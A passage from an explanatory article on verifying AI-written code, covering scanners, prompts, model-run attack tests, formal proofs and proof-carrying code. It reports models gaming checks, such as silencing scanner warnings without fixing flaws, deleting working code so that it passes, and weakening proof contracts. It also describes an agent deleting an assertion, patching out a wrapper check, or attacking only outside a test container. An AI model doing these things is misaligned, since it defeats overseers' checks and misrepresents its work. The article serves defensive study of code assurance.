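Lunghi and colleagues also tried showing each warning to the model while it was writing, so that it could rewrite the flagged line. On RiskyPy, this raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. But the model reached 63.5% without a scanner, by criticising and revising its own code. A model can also use a warning to avoid triggering it again without removing the flaw. Across 12 comparisons on RiskyPy, methods that used a scanner always produced significantly more working programs without warnings, but according to the judge, security improved significantly in only two.

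Models sometimes obey warnings that are wrong. BaxBench requires each application to accept connections from outside its container, and a Semgrep rule warns against the setting that allows this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt gave the task priority. Neither the tests nor the attacks could then reach the application, so it counted as resisting the attacks.

Code can pass a security check because its working parts have been deleted. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) describes a program that created files correctly but had a security flaw. After the researchers applied a technique meant to make the model's code safer, only the imports and the function's declaration remained. The new version passed every security check because it did nothing. The researchers also found that CodeQL, a relatively advanced scanner,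 can miss over 20% of flaws.

Asking for secure code in the prompt has had little effect on warnings, at least with older models. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B, both from 2024, on 424 risky Python tasks. The plainest structured prompt didn't mention security, while the strictest asked for secure code and warned of malicious inputs. With the strictest prompt, the share of files with a warning was 72.0% for GPT-4o, down from 76.3% with the plainest, and 65.0% for Llama, down from 75.0%. Llama also failed to produce code for 150 tasks with the strictest prompt, compared with 51 with the plainest, so part of its improvement may come from the tasks that dropped out.

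With the stricter prompt, the high-severity share of GPT-4o's warnings fell from 20.8% to 13.6%, and the low-severity share rose from 32.0% to 43.5%. In a sample of 15 tasks, GPT-4o replaced or removed a construct that the task had explicitly requested in three cases with the plainest prompt and nine with the strictest. Urmi and colleagues measured security with scanners, so they may have missed both flaws and improvements. When they read files without warnings, they found some programs that ran database commands supplied by the user and others that could exhaust the computer's memory.

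### Attack tests

A more direct way to find out whether code is exploitable is to attack it. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, did this with code that scanners had passed:

1. Bandit and Semgrep scanned 1,355 Python samples and reported nothing for 654 of them.
2. A small language model, gpt-5.4-nano, read those 654 files and listed 394 suspected flaws in 235 of them.
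3. The same model wrote attacks for each suspected flaw and ran them in isolated containers. A flaw counted as confirmed if at least three of five runs demonstrated it.

The attacks confirmed 120 flaws in 83 files, or 12.7% of the files that had passed the scanners. Including partial successes brings the total to 95 files, or 14.5%.

These figures are weak evidence about ordinary model-written code. Of the 120 confirmed flaws, 106 came from RedCode, a benchmark of deliberately dangerous code. On SecurityEval, a set of more typical programming tasks, the attacks confirmed only two of 37 suspected flaws. The same model also did both steps, so it could confirm its own mistakes. It confirmed all 29 suspected flaws in two categories involving weak random numbers, where the "attack" may only have shown that the program used an ordinary random number generator instead of a secure one.

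On the other hand, the true number of exploitable files could be higher, because the model attacked only files it already suspected. Its attacks also failed to trigger 208 of the 394 suspected flaws, and some of those could still be exploitable. The two model-driven stages took nearly 29 hours, compared with 77 seconds for the scanners, so a team would probably reserve attack tests for its most exposed code.

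Attack tests have a clear advantage over reading the code because they exercise the program in the mode in which it actually runs. A tester who entered a wrong password into pysaml2 would have found its flaw only if the program was running in optimised mode.

Testers can also use *fuzzing*, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes. Without its assertions, the cone function doesn't crash when given a radius of −3, so a fuzzer would miss the bug. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that bugs that break a program's implicit rules rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Assertions help because they turn a broken rule into an error that a fuzzer can detect. Anthropic also tried four ways of finding such bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best.

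### Proofs

A proof can make a run-time check unnecessary by showing in advance that every caller meets the precondition. In Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, a programmer states preconditions with the keyword `requires`. The function that reads an area from a list could look like this:

```
method AreaAt(areas: array<real>, i: int) returns (a: real)
  requires 0 <= i < areas.Length
{
  a := areas[i];
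}
```

Dafny tries to prove the condition at every call and reports an error if it can't. If i comes from a user, the caller has to test it first:

```
if 0 <= i < areas.Length {
  a := AreaAt(areas, i);
} else {
  print "no such cone";
}
```

The program still validates its input, but Dafny has now proved that no call can skip the validation. The `requires` line produces no instructions in the finished program, so it adds no running time and leaves no check to switch off. Dafny's own `assert` statement works the same way. It gives the prover an intermediate fact to establish, and if the proof fails, the programmer finds out before the program runs.

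Models can now write many formally verified programs. *ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from about 12,800 competition problems with Python solutions. For each problem, a model writes a Dafny contract and tests, then a program and any hints the prover needs. The system produced 2,751 programs with complete proofs. It succeeded on 47.1% of easy problems and 19.9% of very hard ones, but these rates may be too high, because the successes used to calculate them add up to 4,417, more than the number of programs produced.

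Repeated error correction tended to weaken the postconditions, so Bakšys and colleagues fixed the contract before the model wrote the program. The final version had to keep exactly the same preconditions and at least the same postconditions. Without the rule on preconditions, a model could make any proof easy by adding preconditions that excluded every difficult input.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, on the results. On DafnySynthesis, a benchmark of basic programming problems, the share of tasks it solved within five attempts rose from 15.8% to 65.8%. A solution counted if Dafny could prove it and its contract was not trivial.

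Proofs about existing software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Each library already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that pass generated data to it. The project turned these tests into statements about every possible input, which Claude then proved. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

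The proofs have precise limits, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists:

- They cover 239 test programs, not every way of using the libraries.
- They cover inputs smaller than 64 MB.
- They apply to programs with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, compiled for RISC-V chips and running on a mathematical model of Linux.
- They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

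Within those limits, the proofs give a far stronger guarantee than any test could. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try a noticeable fraction of them. The proofs also show that no such input can make an assertion in these programs fail, which is the standard SQLite's developers set before they switch an assertion off.

But a program can exit normally with a wrong answer, such as a negative area. Ruling that out requires proving a statement about the result, which the project did for the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format. According to OpenNET, the proof shows that the code matches the format's published standard.

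Such proofs may not stay limited to RISC-V chips, which most servers and laptops don't use. Eight days after Anthropic's report, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof about a complete Linux program for 64-bit x86, the chip design that most servers and laptops do use. Like Anthropic's proofs, it concerns the compiled program, so it holds even if the compiler has bugs.

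Every proof relies on something unproved. In kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers*, a programmer examined a version of zlib that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, and found a bug in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The proof did not cover the runtime.

A proof can also be about a simplified copy of the code. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, had a model describe a software package in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome this as a way to find bugs but argue that it doesn't show that the code is correct. They think the hard part is now choosing what to prove and how to model the program. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the faulty contracts that Verus accepted support their point.

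### Who controls the check

An assertion is part of the code it checks, so whoever writes the code can also change the assertion. If a program keeps stopping on a radius of −3, an agent can make the error disappear by finding and fixing the source of the −3 or by deleting `assert r > 0`. Someone who has reason to distrust the author therefore can't rely on the author's assertions alone.

A team could write the check itself and keep it in a file that the agent isn't allowed to edit:

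```
def checked_area(r, h):
    if not (0 < r < math.inf and 0 < h < math.inf):
        raise ValueError("invalid inputs")
    return agent_code.lateralsurface_cone(r, h)
```

This protects against an agent's mistakes but not against a hostile program. In Python, code in one file can replace a function in another while the program runs, so the agent's code could swap `checked_area` for a version without the check. It could also change the value inside a frozen `Length`. To prevent this, the team would have to run the agent's code as a separate process with few permissions, and check the data that passes between that process and their own code.

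Scanners and attack tests run outside the program, which gives the team more control, but the code's author can still influence the result. Bandit skips any line with a `# nosec` comment unless it is set to ignore such comments. A program could also run harmlessly in a test container and attack only when it detects a real server.

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula proposed *proof-carrying code* for running programs from untrusted authors. It works like this:

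1. The person or system that will run the code publishes a safety policy, such as a list of the memory areas it may read and change.
2. The author writes the program and a proof that it follows the policy.
3. The recipient works out, from the program it actually received, the exact statement that needs proof.
4. A small checker confirms that the author's proof establishes that statement, and only then does the program run.

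The recipient doesn't have to trust the program's author, or even know who it is, because the recipient derives the statement to be proved from the program and runs the checker. If the author supplies a false proof, the checker rejects it. If someone alters the program on the way, the recipient derives a new statement from the altered version, and the old proof either fails or still shows that the program is safe.

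This arrangement suits AI models well because a proof can be checked mechanically, even though finding one can be very hard. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Anthropic's project worked similarly. The properties came from existing fuzz tests, and the core of the proof tool Rocq checked what Claude had written. The company also invited outsiders to verify the results and published some of the parts that the proofs assume are correct.

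The recipient still has to write a policy that rules out the specific harm. The backup function that deleted the user's folder would pass a policy that only restricts memory, but a policy listing the files the function may delete would stop it.
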